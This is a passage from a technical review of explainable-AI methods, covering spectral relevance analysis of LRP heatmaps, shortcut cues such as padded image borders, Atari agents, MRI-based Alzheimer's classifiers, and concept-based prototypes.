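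On the Fisher vector heatmaps, horses ranked first and boats second, with a noticeable jump in value to cars in third place. The jump is more informative than the ranks, because some class has to come first even if none contains separate groups. Horses ranked fourth on the photographs and sixth on the network's heatmaps, so their low value on the Fisher vector heatmaps reflected more than the variety of the pictures.

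The boat heatmaps had one or two small groups loosely connected to the main one. The classifier's reliance on water was clearest in photographs it had classified correctly. A person in front of the water counted as evidence against the class, as the boats themselves often did, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network, but the Fisher vector classifier gave strong evidence against a boat and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

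When the researchers clustered the boat photographs rather than their relevance heatmaps, they found groups of similar-looking scenes and one outlier, a sunset. Nothing in those groups indicated that a model might be using the water instead of the boat.

The reliance on water was also already known, but the ranking supports using eigenvalues as a screening tool. Someone who knew nothing about the 2015 results and inspected only the first two classes would have found both the tag and the water. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and the researchers already knew which classes were suspicious.

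The ranking worked less well for aeroplanes, because the eigenvalues did not clearly show the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on plain backgrounds. The background mattered mainly in the upper half of the picture, especially at the top left, and anything that interrupted it counted against the aeroplane class. Bach and colleagues had already identified the sky as a cue, but Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that the classifier had learned "uniform background" more than "sky".

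### The aeroplane borders

The network's aeroplane heatmaps ranked only third, but they had large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues, which was unusual for that model. The t-SNE map separated a small group of photographs from the rest. In their heatmaps, much of the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges, where there was no aeroplane.

The edges came from the way the researchers prepared the images. To make the photographs square for the network, they scaled each one until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the missing space by repeating the outermost pixels, and kept only the central 227 × 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph becomes 256 × 192 pixels, so the padding adds 32 rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. About 17 rows of each remain after cropping, together making up 15 percent of the network's input.

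In a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, the outermost pixels are usually sky, and repeating them produces a smooth blue band. The network had learned to use these bands as evidence of an aeroplane. This couldn't be detected from the test score, because the researchers had padded the training and test photographs in the same way.

The team's manual review had missed this artefact, and the earlier measure of context didn't reveal it either. Suppose the box around an aeroplane covers 30 percent of the picture and receives 70 percent of the positive relevance. The remaining 30 percent of the relevance is spread over 70 percent of the picture, so μ is only 0.18. The ratio can therefore be low even when the border contributes substantially, and averaging over the class dilutes that contribution further if only some photographs have a smooth border.

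Clustering the photographs themselves gave a similar-looking but less useful result. Aeroplanes against clear blue sky formed one group, and aeroplanes on the ground made up most of the rest. Only the heatmaps showed that the network was using the border in some of the blue-sky photographs.

### Changing the padding

To test this explanation, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in six ways and compared the network's average aeroplane score with its score under the original padding. The results for photographs of aeroplanes were:

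| Method | What happens at the edges | Change in the aeroplane score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied border | Repeats the outermost pixels | None (the original method) |
| Mirror | Reflects the nearby part of the picture | Fell |
| Crop | Adds nothing and cuts the longer sides | Fell |
| Sky blue | Adds one blue taken from a test photograph | Fell, but less than with cropping |
| Random colour | Adds one colour chosen at random | Fell considerably more than with sky blue |
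| Random noise | Gives each added pixel a random value | Fell the most |

The order suggests that both smoothness and colour matter, because noise is not smooth and a random colour is smooth but usually the wrong colour. In the two aeroplane photographs shown in the paper, sky-blue padding raised the score slightly. It also strengthened the relevance at the border in one photograph and may have created it in the other. Noise removed the relevance at the border and left the centre of the heatmap almost unchanged.

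On photographs without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable uniform colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. A border of noise looks unlike anything in the training data and might lower the score for any class. Cropping is also hard to interpret, since it removes part of the scene and enlarges the rest. The increase from uniform padding answers much of the objection that unfamiliar borders simply disrupt the network, because general disruption wouldn't explain why a blue band raises the aeroplane score for a picture of something else.

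The researchers then split the photographs without aeroplanes by shape. About 3,800 were landscape and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were portrait and needed it at the sides. Uniform padding raised the aeroplane score more in the landscape photographs. This matches the heatmaps, in which the top and bottom borders received much more relevance than the sides. The researchers attribute this to aeroplane photographs having plain sky at both the top and the bottom, because a camera pointed upwards tends to leave out roofs and trees.

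The experiment measured changes in the score, not in the number of correct decisions, so it doesn't show how often the border determined the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues say the network did not depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes. They also warn that it might produce many false detections of aeroplanes if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky, but they didn't test this.

Even so, this is the strongest result in the 2019 paper. The clusters drew attention to an overlooked feature in a model that the same group had previously described as ignoring context. The group then confirmed the feature's effect by changing the images.

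### What the game-playing networks had learned

For the Atari experiments, the researchers trained networks using a design that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. The network receives the last four frames of the game, reduced to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, but 10 percent of the time it picks one at random.

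In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to clear a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can bounce around above the bricks, removing many of them without risk. The trained network did this on the left side.

Before turning to SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to follow how this behaviour developed. They saved the network 200 times during training and computed heatmaps for the same 1,000 frames at each stage. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they calculated

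$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{relevance in frame}} \cdot \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

An object that covers 1 percent of the frame and receives 5 percent of the relevance has an *r* of 5. Over six training runs, the ball became relevant first and the paddle a little later. The relevance of the tunnel area began to rise after roughly 40 of the 200 stages and levelled off around the 80th. In a network with fewer layers for combining features, the tunnel area's relevance never rose, and the network returned the ball only about three times out of four.

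The shift in strategy was visible only with LRP. When the researchers repeated the measurement with sensitivity analysis, which records how strongly small changes to each pixel would affect the output, the tunnel received no weight at any stage. The two methods measure different things, so this doesn't show that either is wrong, but clusters of their heatmaps could look quite different.

In Video Pinball, the network never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, but not often enough to incur the penalty for tilting. It first moved the ball through a passage at the upper right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it repeatedly through a passage at the upper left to collect points. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. A reader could also have learned from a log of the network's actions that it didn't use them, but not which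 objects it relied on to time its nudges.

### Clustering the games

The researchers recorded about 95 seconds of each game, which gave 931 time points for Breakout and 941 for Video Pinball. They clustered the frames and the heatmaps separately.

The Breakout heatmaps formed two or three groups, with two eigenvalues close to zero followed by two fairly large gaps. The largest group covered the early game, up to about time point 300, when most of the wall was intact. A smaller, clearly separate group began around time point 850, after the network had opened the tunnel and sent the ball above the wall.

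The Video Pinball heatmaps had three eigenvalues very close to zero and then a smaller gap. One group contained the opening phase, when the ball was near the upper right passage, and the end of the recording, when the network had lost control of the ball and was bringing it back into position. These periods made up about 30 percent of the game. The other two groups came mainly from the long scoring phase at the upper left, which took up about half the game. They differed in whether the ball was high or low, so SpRAy again divided one strategy by the position of a feature.

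Clustering the heatmaps put the beginning and end of the Pinball recording in the same group because the network was relying on similar things in both. Cutting the recording into consecutive pieces would have separated them.

The raw frames had a series of eigenvalues close to zero in both games. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as a split into many small clusters, mostly consecutive stretches of play. In Breakout, the wall loses bricks as the game goes on, so a frame usually looks most like the frames just before and after it. The heatmaps give little weight to bricks that don't affect the current decision, so heatmaps from different parts of the game can look alike.

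The small eigenvalues are weaker evidence of fragmentation than they appear, because a long chain of frames with no groups also produces small eigenvalues. If each of the 931 Breakout frames were linked only to the three frames on either side, the ten smallest eigenvalues would all be below 0.003. But the t-SNE maps did show many dense groups of frames, so there was probably some real fragmentation.

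The researchers had already described these phases from watching the games and the heatmaps, and they present the clusters as recovering them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) had also found similar phases in Breakout by clustering. In *Graying the black box*, they recorded the activity of a Breakout network's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and drew a t-SNE map of it. Some clusters contained states in which the network was opening a tunnel on the left, and others contained states after the tunnel was open. A separate cluster contained states in which a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. An automatic version of their method recovered most of the same structure.

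SpRAy's contribution to the Atari analysis was therefore to show that the main phases can be recovered from heatmaps alone. Because the analysis used only one recording per game, it doesn't show whether the same groups would appear in other recordings of the same network or in networks from other training runs.

### Does a Breakout network aim for tunnels?

Besides identifying a phase, Lapuschkin and colleagues took the relevance that stayed above the wall, even when the ball was below it, as clear evidence of a strategy to send the ball there. The heatmaps fit that reading, but they would also fit a network that had learned to hit the ball towards one familiar part of the screen.

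Later tests on other networks favour the second possibility. *ToyBox* (2018) introduced versions of Atari games that researchers can modify. One test gave Breakout agents a wall with a tunnel blocked by a single brick, and repeated this for every brick position. The agents sent the ball to predictable places regardless of the layout, whereas an agent that had learned to use tunnels in general should have finished the tunnel quickly wherever it was.

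Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used the same software to test the heatmaps. They began with a frame in which the area around a tunnel was highly relevant, then moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene. If the network had responded to the tunnel itself, the relevance should have moved with it. Instead, the relevance changed in strength and pattern, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. They concluded that the relevance depended heavily on location.

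They used a different training method and three kinds of heatmap other than LRP, so their result doesn't directly refute the 2019 interpretation. But the network in the 2019 study also behaved in a way that suggests limited generality. After losing the ball late in the game with the paddle far from the centre, it kept selecting the move-right action and didn't press the button that releases a new ball. The game resumed only when the program pressed that button at random, although the network had released new balls without difficulty earlier in the game.

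## Larger image collections and medical scans

Lapuschkin and colleagues could examine every set of heatmaps themselves because they had only 20 PASCAL classes and two Atari games. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the earlier estimate of 83 hours of inspection covers only one clustering of one set of heatmaps per class. Dividing each set into two, three, four and then five clusters, as CoRelAy's worked example does, gives 14 clusters per class and raises the total to 233 hours. Adding relevance from one hidden layer doubles that total.

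### Ranking a thousand classes

Ranking classes by the second eigenvalue, as the 2019 work did, is less useful for a thousand classes. A few near-duplicate photographs can bring that eigenvalue to exactly zero, and all the classes where this happens tie for first place.

Anders and colleagues ranked classes by a separability score, τ, which they computed for layers of the image network VGG-16. Their work first appeared as a preprint in 2019, and the journal version followed in 2022. The score is based on Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the direction along which labelled groups differ most. For a direction $v$, Fisher's criterion is

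$$J(v) = \frac{v' S_b v}{v' S_w v}$$

The between-group scatter $S_b$ measures how far the cluster centres lie from the overall centre, weighting each cluster by its size. The within-group scatter $S_w$ measures how far the members of each cluster lie from that cluster's centre. A class scores highly when its clusters are compact and far apart.

In the six-heatmap graph with one added link, for example, one trio has the values 0.445, 0.445 and 0.322 in the second column of the spectral embedding, which average 0.404. The other trio has the same values with a minus sign. The between-group scatter is 6 × 0.404², or 0.98, and the within-group scatter is 0.02, so the criterion is about 48.

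A class without groups still scores above zero. For example, splitting the chain of 31 heatmaps, in which the watermark gradually fades, at its midpoint gives a score of about 4. The score also rises with the number of clusters, whether or not they are real. Dividing points spread evenly along a line into two, three or four equal parts gives scores of 3, 8 and 15. Scores are therefore comparable only between classes divided into the same number of clusters, and even then a moderate score may mean very little.

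The coordinates also matter, especially for rare confounders. In the earlier example, 300 ordinary heatmaps are spread along a line of length 1, and ten tagged ones lie at a distance of 1 from its end. Separating the tagged heatmaps gives a value of only 0.9, compared with 3 for an evenly spread, untagged class, because ten heatmaps add little to the between-group scatter. A spectral embedding can reverse this result. If no link joins the tagged heatmaps to the others, each group shrinks to a point, the within-group scatter falls to zero, and the value has no upper limit. However, ten near-duplicate photographs of one harmless scene would have the same effect.

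Anders and colleagues checked the class ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen class with an artefact ranks above a randomly chosen class without one. Random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even with a high AUC, someone may have to inspect many clean classes to find the ones with artefacts. If ten of 1,000 classes have artefacts and the AUC is 0.9, each of those ten has on average 99 clean classes above it.

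A low rank doesn't rule out a confounder either, because if the classifier uses the same confounder throughout the class, there may be no distinct clusters to find. The ranking is only a guide to which classes to inspect first.

### Digits, photographs, faces and skin lesions

Colour was the planted confounder in the handwritten digits, so the researchers knew which images contained it and could check the clusters against that information. Planting a colour also makes it easy to test the classifier separately, by changing a digit's colour while keeping its shape.

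Anders and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to compare their method with Spectral Signatures, which detects planted backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them the wrong label, so that the network learns to produce that label whenever the pattern is present. Spectral Signatures takes the activity of a hidden layer for all training images with one label, finds the direction in which that activity varies most, and flags the images that lie furthest out along it.

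Spectral Signatures analyzes a network's hidden activity, while SpRAy analyzes relevance heatmaps. Hidden activity includes features that the network registers but may not use for the class in question, whereas relevance is meant to count only what contributed to the output. Spectral Signatures also returns a list of suspicious images, while SpRAy returns groups that a person still has to interpret.

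A backdoor is probably easier to find than most natural confounders. An image of an aeroplane labelled "bird" contains no bird, so the network has to rely on the planted pattern to fit the label. A horse photograph with a source tag also contains a horse, so the network can use both. A method that finds backdoors well may therefore not do as well at finding tags, hurdles or padded borders.

The ImageNet analysis is the best demonstration of SpRAy on a large collection, because nobody had planted the artefacts. The mannequins in the "stole" class, unlike copyright tags, are real objects in the scene, and shops do display stoles on them. A network that relies on mannequins could do well on catalogue pictures and fail on pictures of people wearing stoles, so whether this reliance is a fault depends on what the classifier is for.

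SpRAy contributed much less to the results on faces and skin lesions. In Adience, a collection of face photographs labelled by age and gender, the suspicious feature was the shirt collar, and the researchers picked out the collar images by hand. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, the suspicious feature was the coloured plasters beside some lesions, which were already a known problem. The preprint shows no SpRAy clusters for either collection. These cases are evidence about correcting a model once a confounder is known, but they don't show that clustering would have found the collars or the plasters.

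Anders and colleagues call the correction methods Class Artifact Compensation. The methods suppress a confounder either by training the network further or by adding layers to the finished network. They also provide some evidence about whether the original model used the confounder, since suppressing a feature that the model ignored should barely change its predictions.

### Alzheimer's disease and skull-stripping

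Two 2025 studies from Graz used SpRAy on networks that classify brain scans. Scans suit the method better than photographs because they can be aligned to a shared template, but their heatmaps are harder to interpret. A copyright tag is plainly irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a horse, whereas a bright region in a brain heatmap could reflect the disease, the scanner or the software that prepared the image.

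*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied a routine preparation step in which software removes everything outside the brain. The study used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all selected from ADNI, a widely used American collection. All scans from one person went into the same part of the data, so nobody in the test set also appeared in the training set.

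Before training, the researchers aligned every scan to the MNI152 template and then made eight versions of the data, four with the whole head and four with the skull removed. In each set of four, one version kept the normal grey values and three were binary, with each point white if its brightness exceeded a threshold and black otherwise. The thresholds were 13.75, 27.5 and 41.25 percent of the typical brightness of white matter. The lowest threshold turns almost the whole brain white, so a skull-stripped scan becomes little more than a silhouette. Higher thresholds also bring out the fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

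For each version, they trained a small network up to 30 times, with ten ways of splitting the data and three random starts. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, Austrian scans | Skull removed, ADNI | Skull removed, Austrian scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey values | 71.1 | 72.3 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
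| Binary, 13.75% | about 62.5 | 52.5 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Binary, 27.5% | 72.7 | 51.9 | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Binary, 41.25% | 78.0 | 69.5 | 81.6 | about 68 |

On the ADNI scans, removing the skull raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and then discarding all the grey values lowered it by at most 3.5. The networks still reached 78 percent accuracy from little more than a silhouette of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on volume and shape and made little use of the texture of grey and white matter.

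The claim in the paper's abstract that performance was stable across the preprocessing conditions is too broad. It holds fairly well for the four skull-stripped versions and for the whole-head version with the highest threshold, but the other three versions did clearly worse. Of 600 statistical comparisons with the skull-stripped grey-value network, 120 showed a significant difference, and about 100 of those involved these three versions. The lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that performance was equal, because each test set held only about 300 scans from some 54 people and correcting for 600 comparisons makes small differences hard to detect.

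Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks use the same features, so the researchers also compared heatmaps, using an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. In the skull-stripped grey-value network, the relevance lay mostly along the boundary of the brain tissue. Its heatmaps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the three skull-stripped binary networks, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of the whole-head networks. The closest match was the network trained on near-silhouettes. These correlations support the claim about shape, although even 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

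### Is brain volume a Clever Hans cue?

Tinauer and colleagues call the result a Clever Hans effect. That seems questionable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and shrinkage is a well-established sign of the disease. They argue more convincingly that skull-stripping creates an artificially sharp edge, which steers the network towards the outline and away from subtler changes in the tissue.

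This could matter in practice. On the Austrian scans, the skull-stripped grey-value network lost about nine points while the whole-head network lost nothing, and the advantage of skull-stripping shrank from 10.5 points to 0.6. The researchers compared brain volumes across the collections and found that, after skull-stripping, volumes in the Austrian scans were systematically offset from those in the ADNI scans. A network that had learned to judge volume on one collection would misjudge it on the other.

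This explanation can't be complete. The accuracy of the whole-head network with the 27.5 percent threshold fell by 21 points, from 72.7 to little better than chance, although the skull had been left in the images and the volume distributions were similar. Reducing the images to black and white apparently made the networks fragile in some other way. The Austrian patients and controls came from two separate studies, and differences between those studies could also have affected the results.

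### What clustering added to the skull-stripping study

The SpRAy analysis appears in the study's supplement. Tinauer and colleagues reduced the scans and heatmaps to 2 mm resolution, clustered both, chose the number of groups from the largest eigengap, and averaged the heatmaps in each group. The heatmaps needed no separate alignment because the networks had received aligned scans.

They compared the groups of heatmaps with the diagnoses. Among the three networks they examined most closely, only the whole-head network with the 41.25 percent threshold had groups that matched the split between patients and healthy people. In its patient group, relevance was concentrated in the left insular cortex, a folded region deep in the side of the brain. A third group looked similar but also had relevance on the skull. The groups from the skull-stripped networks did not match the diagnoses, even though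 the grey-value network was slightly more accurate than the whole-head one.

The researchers suggest that skull-stripping and heavy preprocessing may have introduced biases that changed which features the networks used. A simpler possibility is that the networks relied on a single strategy based on brain volume. Such a strategy has to use the same boundary in everyone, so the heatmaps may look much the same for a large brain and a small one. They would then probably not separate by diagnosis, whether or not the strategy is a good one.

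Relevance on the skull is the closest clustering comes to a discovery here, because skull brightness is not an obvious sign of dementia. The study didn't follow this up by editing the skull in those scans and rerunning the same network. The binary network trained on scans without skulls reached 81.6 percent, so a network can do well without the skull, but that was a different network and may have learned something else.

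Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the classification errors. For the skull-stripped grey-value network, the healthy people wrongly classified as patients formed two groups, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and the other with more prominent ventricles. The patients it missed formed a single group. These groups could help a radiologist decide which scans to review, since enlarged ventricles can also occur in healthy old age, but they must have been small.

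SpRAy contributed little to the study's main conclusion. The evidence that shape was sufficient came from the binary images, and the evidence of poor transfer came from the Austrian scans. Averaging the heatmaps had already shown the relevance at the edge of the brain.

### Iron maps

The second study relied on clustering much more heavily. It is the one described earlier in which Tinauer and colleagues clustered heatmaps both before and after warping them to a template. The networks received R2* maps, which record how quickly the MRI signal decays at each point in the brain. The scanner measures the signal several times in quick succession, and software fits the curve

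$$S(t) = S(0)\, e^{-t R_2^*}$$

Here the scanner took six measurements 4.92 milliseconds apart. The signal at the last measurement is 61 percent of that at the first if R2* is 20 per second, and 37 percent if it is 40 per second. In grey matter, R2* has a close positive correlation with iron concentration. Patients with Alzheimer's disease often have more iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, so the researchers thought a good network should use R2* values from that region.

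They used 226 scans from 117 patients at an outpatient clinic and 226 from 219 matched healthy people in a community study. The three networks had the same classifier design but different inputs or training:

| Network | Accuracy | Groups of heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole head | 64.2% | No match with diagnosis |
| Skull removed | 77.0% | Seemed to follow the brain's outline and volume, and merged after warping |
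| Whole head, with a penalty for relevance outside the brain | 75.9% | Matched diagnosis after warping |

The second and third networks differed in accuracy by 1.1 points, which is less than one scan in a test set of about 68, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the second to the third. The heatmaps suggest that the two networks still worked differently, much as the two PASCAL classifiers did on horses.

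For the network with the penalty, one group of warped heatmaps came entirely from patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia. A second group, mostly from healthy people, had equal relevance on both sides. A third, mixed group had relevance in the left basal ganglia and the surrounding tissue. The researchers suggest that differences in brain structure and imperfect warping may explain the mixed group. They don't explain why the right side should matter more in patients.

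The location is encouraging because the penalty only discouraged relevance outside the brain and did not direct the network to the basal ganglia. Still, the heatmaps can't show that the network was responding to iron. The lateral ventricles lie beside parts of the basal ganglia and often enlarge in Alzheimer's disease, so relevance there could also reflect shape. Changing the R2* values in that region while leaving the anatomy alone would help to distinguish iron from shape, but the study includes no such test.

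Repeated scans are another possible explanation for the all-patient group. The patients had almost two scans each on average, while nearly every healthy person had only one. Two scans of the same brain are likely to produce similar heatmaps, which a nearest-neighbour graph will tend to link. The researchers kept each person's scans in the same data split, which is right for measuring accuracy but leaves the repeats together when they cluster the heatmaps. Some of the similarity among the patients' heatmaps may therefore come from repeated scans of the same people. Rerunning the analysis with one scan per person would show how much.

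## Clustering relevance in hidden layers and by concept

The heatmaps in the study of iron maps couldn't distinguish iron from the shape of the nearby ventricles. All pixel heatmaps have this limitation, because they add together everything the network used at one place. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's eye and a red stripe on its head, but doesn't show whether the network used their colour, their shape or both. Pixel heatmaps also have the opposite problem, because one feature in two places looks like two different features. Clustering relevance from inside the network can reduce both problems.

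### Relevance at a hidden layer

LRP computes relevance for every hidden neuron before computing it for the pixels, so an analyst can cluster the hidden-layer scores instead of the pixel scores. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a hidden layer consists of *channels*. Each channel applies one filter at every position and records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs there. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, which gives 100,352 relevance scores per image.

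If colour and texture activate different channels, their relevance stays separate even when both occur in the same place. Summing each channel's relevance over all positions removes most of the effect of location. Anders and colleagues kept the positions when they applied SpRAy to hidden layers, so their method separates overlapping features but still treats a feature that appears in a new position as a different one.

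Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared pixel and hidden-layer relevance on the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. Some images had a ruler beside the lesion, and the researchers added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to others. The circle is always in the same place, while a ruler can lie at any angle on any side of the lesion. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, and took hidden relevance after the third of its four main blocks. In the map of pixel heatmaps, images with the circle formed a group, but images with rulers were scattered. In the map of hidden-layer relevance, both formed groups.

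Pahde and colleagues summarised each channel by its highest relevance at any position rather than by the sum. A channel with relevance (1, 1, 1, 1) at four positions and one with (4, 0, 0, 0) both sum to 4, but their maxima are 1 and 4. The maximum therefore favours small objects, while the sum gives full weight to features spread over the image, such as a colour cast. The sum also conserves total relevance, although positive and negative values can cancel.

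Both summaries discard position, which sometimes matters. The aeroplane network in the 2019 study relied on smooth blue bands along the padded edges. A channel that detects smooth blue would probably also respond to real sky, so an image with a relevant border and one with relevant sky could get the same summary. An analyst who suspects an artefact of image preparation should therefore still cluster the pixel heatmaps.

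Hidden-layer relevance can be arranged in a table with one row per image and one column per channel. SpRAy groups the rows, but an analyst can also group the columns to find channels that the network uses on the same images. Pahde and colleagues did both. Grouping the columns revealed channels for rulers and for a bluish tint. In chest X-rays that the researchers had artificially brightened, the artefact was easy to find by grouping images but not by grouping channels.

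### Passing relevance through chosen channels

A channel number means nothing to a person, so someone has to find out what each important channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues developed *concept relevance propagation* (CRP) for this purpose. It runs LRP backwards from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all channels to zero except the ones of interest:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, \delta_j \, R_j$$

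Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The rest is the ordinary LRP rule. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the classifier's output through those channels.

For example, in the small network used earlier to explain LRP, hidden neurons A and B received relevance of 4 and 2. Passing relevance only through A gives the two inputs scores of 2 and 2, and passing it only through B gives 6 and −4. These add up to the ordinary scores, 8 and −2. The second input was therefore evidence for the output through A and against it through B, but its total of −2 shows only the net effect.

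By conservation, the scores in a channel's heatmap add up to the relevance that the channel received. Achtibat and colleagues use this total to measure how much the channel contributed to the decision:

$$v_c = \sum_{x,y} R_c(x,y)$$

$R_c(x,y)$ is the relevance of channel *c* at position (*x*, *y*) of the hidden layer. The values of $v_c$ for all channels form the *concept relevance vector*, which is (4, 2) for the small network. One ordinary LRP pass down to the hidden layer computes the whole vector. The extra CRP passes are needed only to show where in the image each channel's relevance lies.

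Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel detects by looking for images in which it is most relevant to a class, rather than most active, because a channel can be very active without affecting the decision. For one channel of VGG-16 and the class "dog", this search returned patches of fur. Splitting the heatmap for an image of a flicker, a kind of woodpecker, by channel showed that the dotted plumage contributed most, although the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head.

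They also tested whether such explanations help people. Participants, 25 for each type of explanation, judged whether a thick black border had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they were right in 89 percent of cases where it had and 73 percent where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the next best of the five methods, they were right in 75 and 53 percent. The participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show how well they would have discovered it themselves. Participants also rated the CRP explanations the least clear.

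### A moved object and a changed cue

Suppose a hidden layer has four positions, one for each quarter of the image, and two channels, one for red and one for stripes. The relevance at each position passes down to the pixels in that quarter. Three images each contain a red, striped object:

| Image | Place of the object | Relevance per quarter (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | Concept relevance vector (red, stripes) |
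| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Top left | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | Bottom right | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | Top left | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 4) |

Images 1 and 2 differ only in where the object is. Their pooled heatmaps are 7.07 apart, while their concept relevance vectors are identical. The object is in the same place in images 1 and 3, but the network relied mostly on colour in one and on stripes in the other. Their pooled heatmaps are identical and their vectors are 2.83 apart. Clustering the heatmaps would group image 1 with image 3, and clustering the vectors would group it with image 2.

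In a real network, moving an object usually changes the vector a little, because the object may reach the edge of the image or line up differently with the hidden layer's grid. In VGG-16, the layer after the convolutions also has separate weights for each position, so the same pattern can have more influence in one place than in another.

### Prototypes as strategies

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used concept relevance vectors to build a method called prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). It works as follows:

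1. For every training image in a class, compute the concept relevance vector and scale it so that the absolute values sum to 1.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors.
3. Take the centre of each part of the mixture as a *prototype*, which represents one strategy.
4. Compute the vector of a new image, measure how likely it is under the mixture, and compare it with the closest prototype.

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several overlapping clouds:

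$$p(v) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

The centre of cloud *i* is $\mu_i$, its covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes its width and tilt, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the data. Fitting usually starts from k-means centres and then adjusts all three parameters. A prototype is an average and may not match any real image, so Dreyer and colleagues show the training image nearest to it.

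The covariance matrix makes the likelihood depend on how much each concept's relevance normally varies. Suppose the relevance of "feather" has a standard deviation of 0.02 among typical flamingo images, that of "water" has one of 0.10, and the two vary independently. A new image that exceeds the prototype by 0.06 on "feather" is three standard deviations away, which lowers its log-likelihood by 4.5. The same excess on "water" is only 0.6 standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.18, although the Euclidean distance from the prototype is the same.

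Subtracting the prototype from the new vector, $v - \mu_i$, shows which concepts make the image unusual. In the paper's flamingo example, the network relied more on water and less on red than in the prototype, because the bird was paler than usual and had a lot of water behind it. An analyst still has to choose the likelihood below which to raise a warning, and an unusual image may well be classified correctly.

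### How mixtures differ from spectral clustering

A Gaussian mixture models each cluster as an ellipsoid, so it needs several clusters to cover a curved group, which then looks like several strategies. Spectral clustering can keep such a group in one cluster. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on whether concept relevance vectors form compact clouds, as Dreyer and colleagues assume they do.

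| | SpRAy's spectral clustering | Gaussian mixture in PCX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about groups | Links between near neighbours hold each group together | Each group is roughly an ellipse |
| Number of groups | A person chooses, often guided by the eigengap | A person chooses |
| New image | Needs a new graph or an approximation | Gets a likelihood and a closest prototype |
| Main difficulty with small groups | Fewer than *k* + 1 members can't stand apart | Too few members to estimate a covariance matrix |

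The mixture's clearest advantage is that it can handle new images. A spectral embedding has coordinates only for the heatmaps in the graph. An analyst can give a new heatmap the label of its nearest neighbours, but this always produces a label and doesn't show whether the heatmap belongs to any known group. The mixture's likelihood can be computed for any vector, so an analyst can use it to monitor a classifier in use.

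PCX has no equivalent of the eigengap for choosing the number of prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work. Using more prototypes made the results less stable when they refitted the mixture on different parts of the data, but separated finer groups. For the "fireboat" class, a single prototype showed boats spraying water, while four prototypes distinguished boats with and without fountains.

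Estimating a covariance matrix takes a lot of data. With 512 channels, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. If an ImageNet class is split into eight prototypes, each would have roughly 160 training images, too few to determine a full covariance matrix without further constraints. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. This instability is a serious weakness when searching for rare confounders.

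### The original evaluation

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on three image networks. In one test they took eight related ImageNet classes at a time, such as eight kinds of snake. They made one prototype for each class and checked whether new images matched the prototype of their own class. Random guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The results below are averages over the networks' layers. Outlier detection is scored by AUC, in percent, for recognising images from other classes of the same family.

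| Vectors and clustering | Correct prototype: VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 | Outlier detection, same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest activity per channel, mixture | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |
| LRP relevance, k-means | 55.7, 62.8, 66.9 | 69.0, 76.7, 77.6 |
| LRP relevance, mixture | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |

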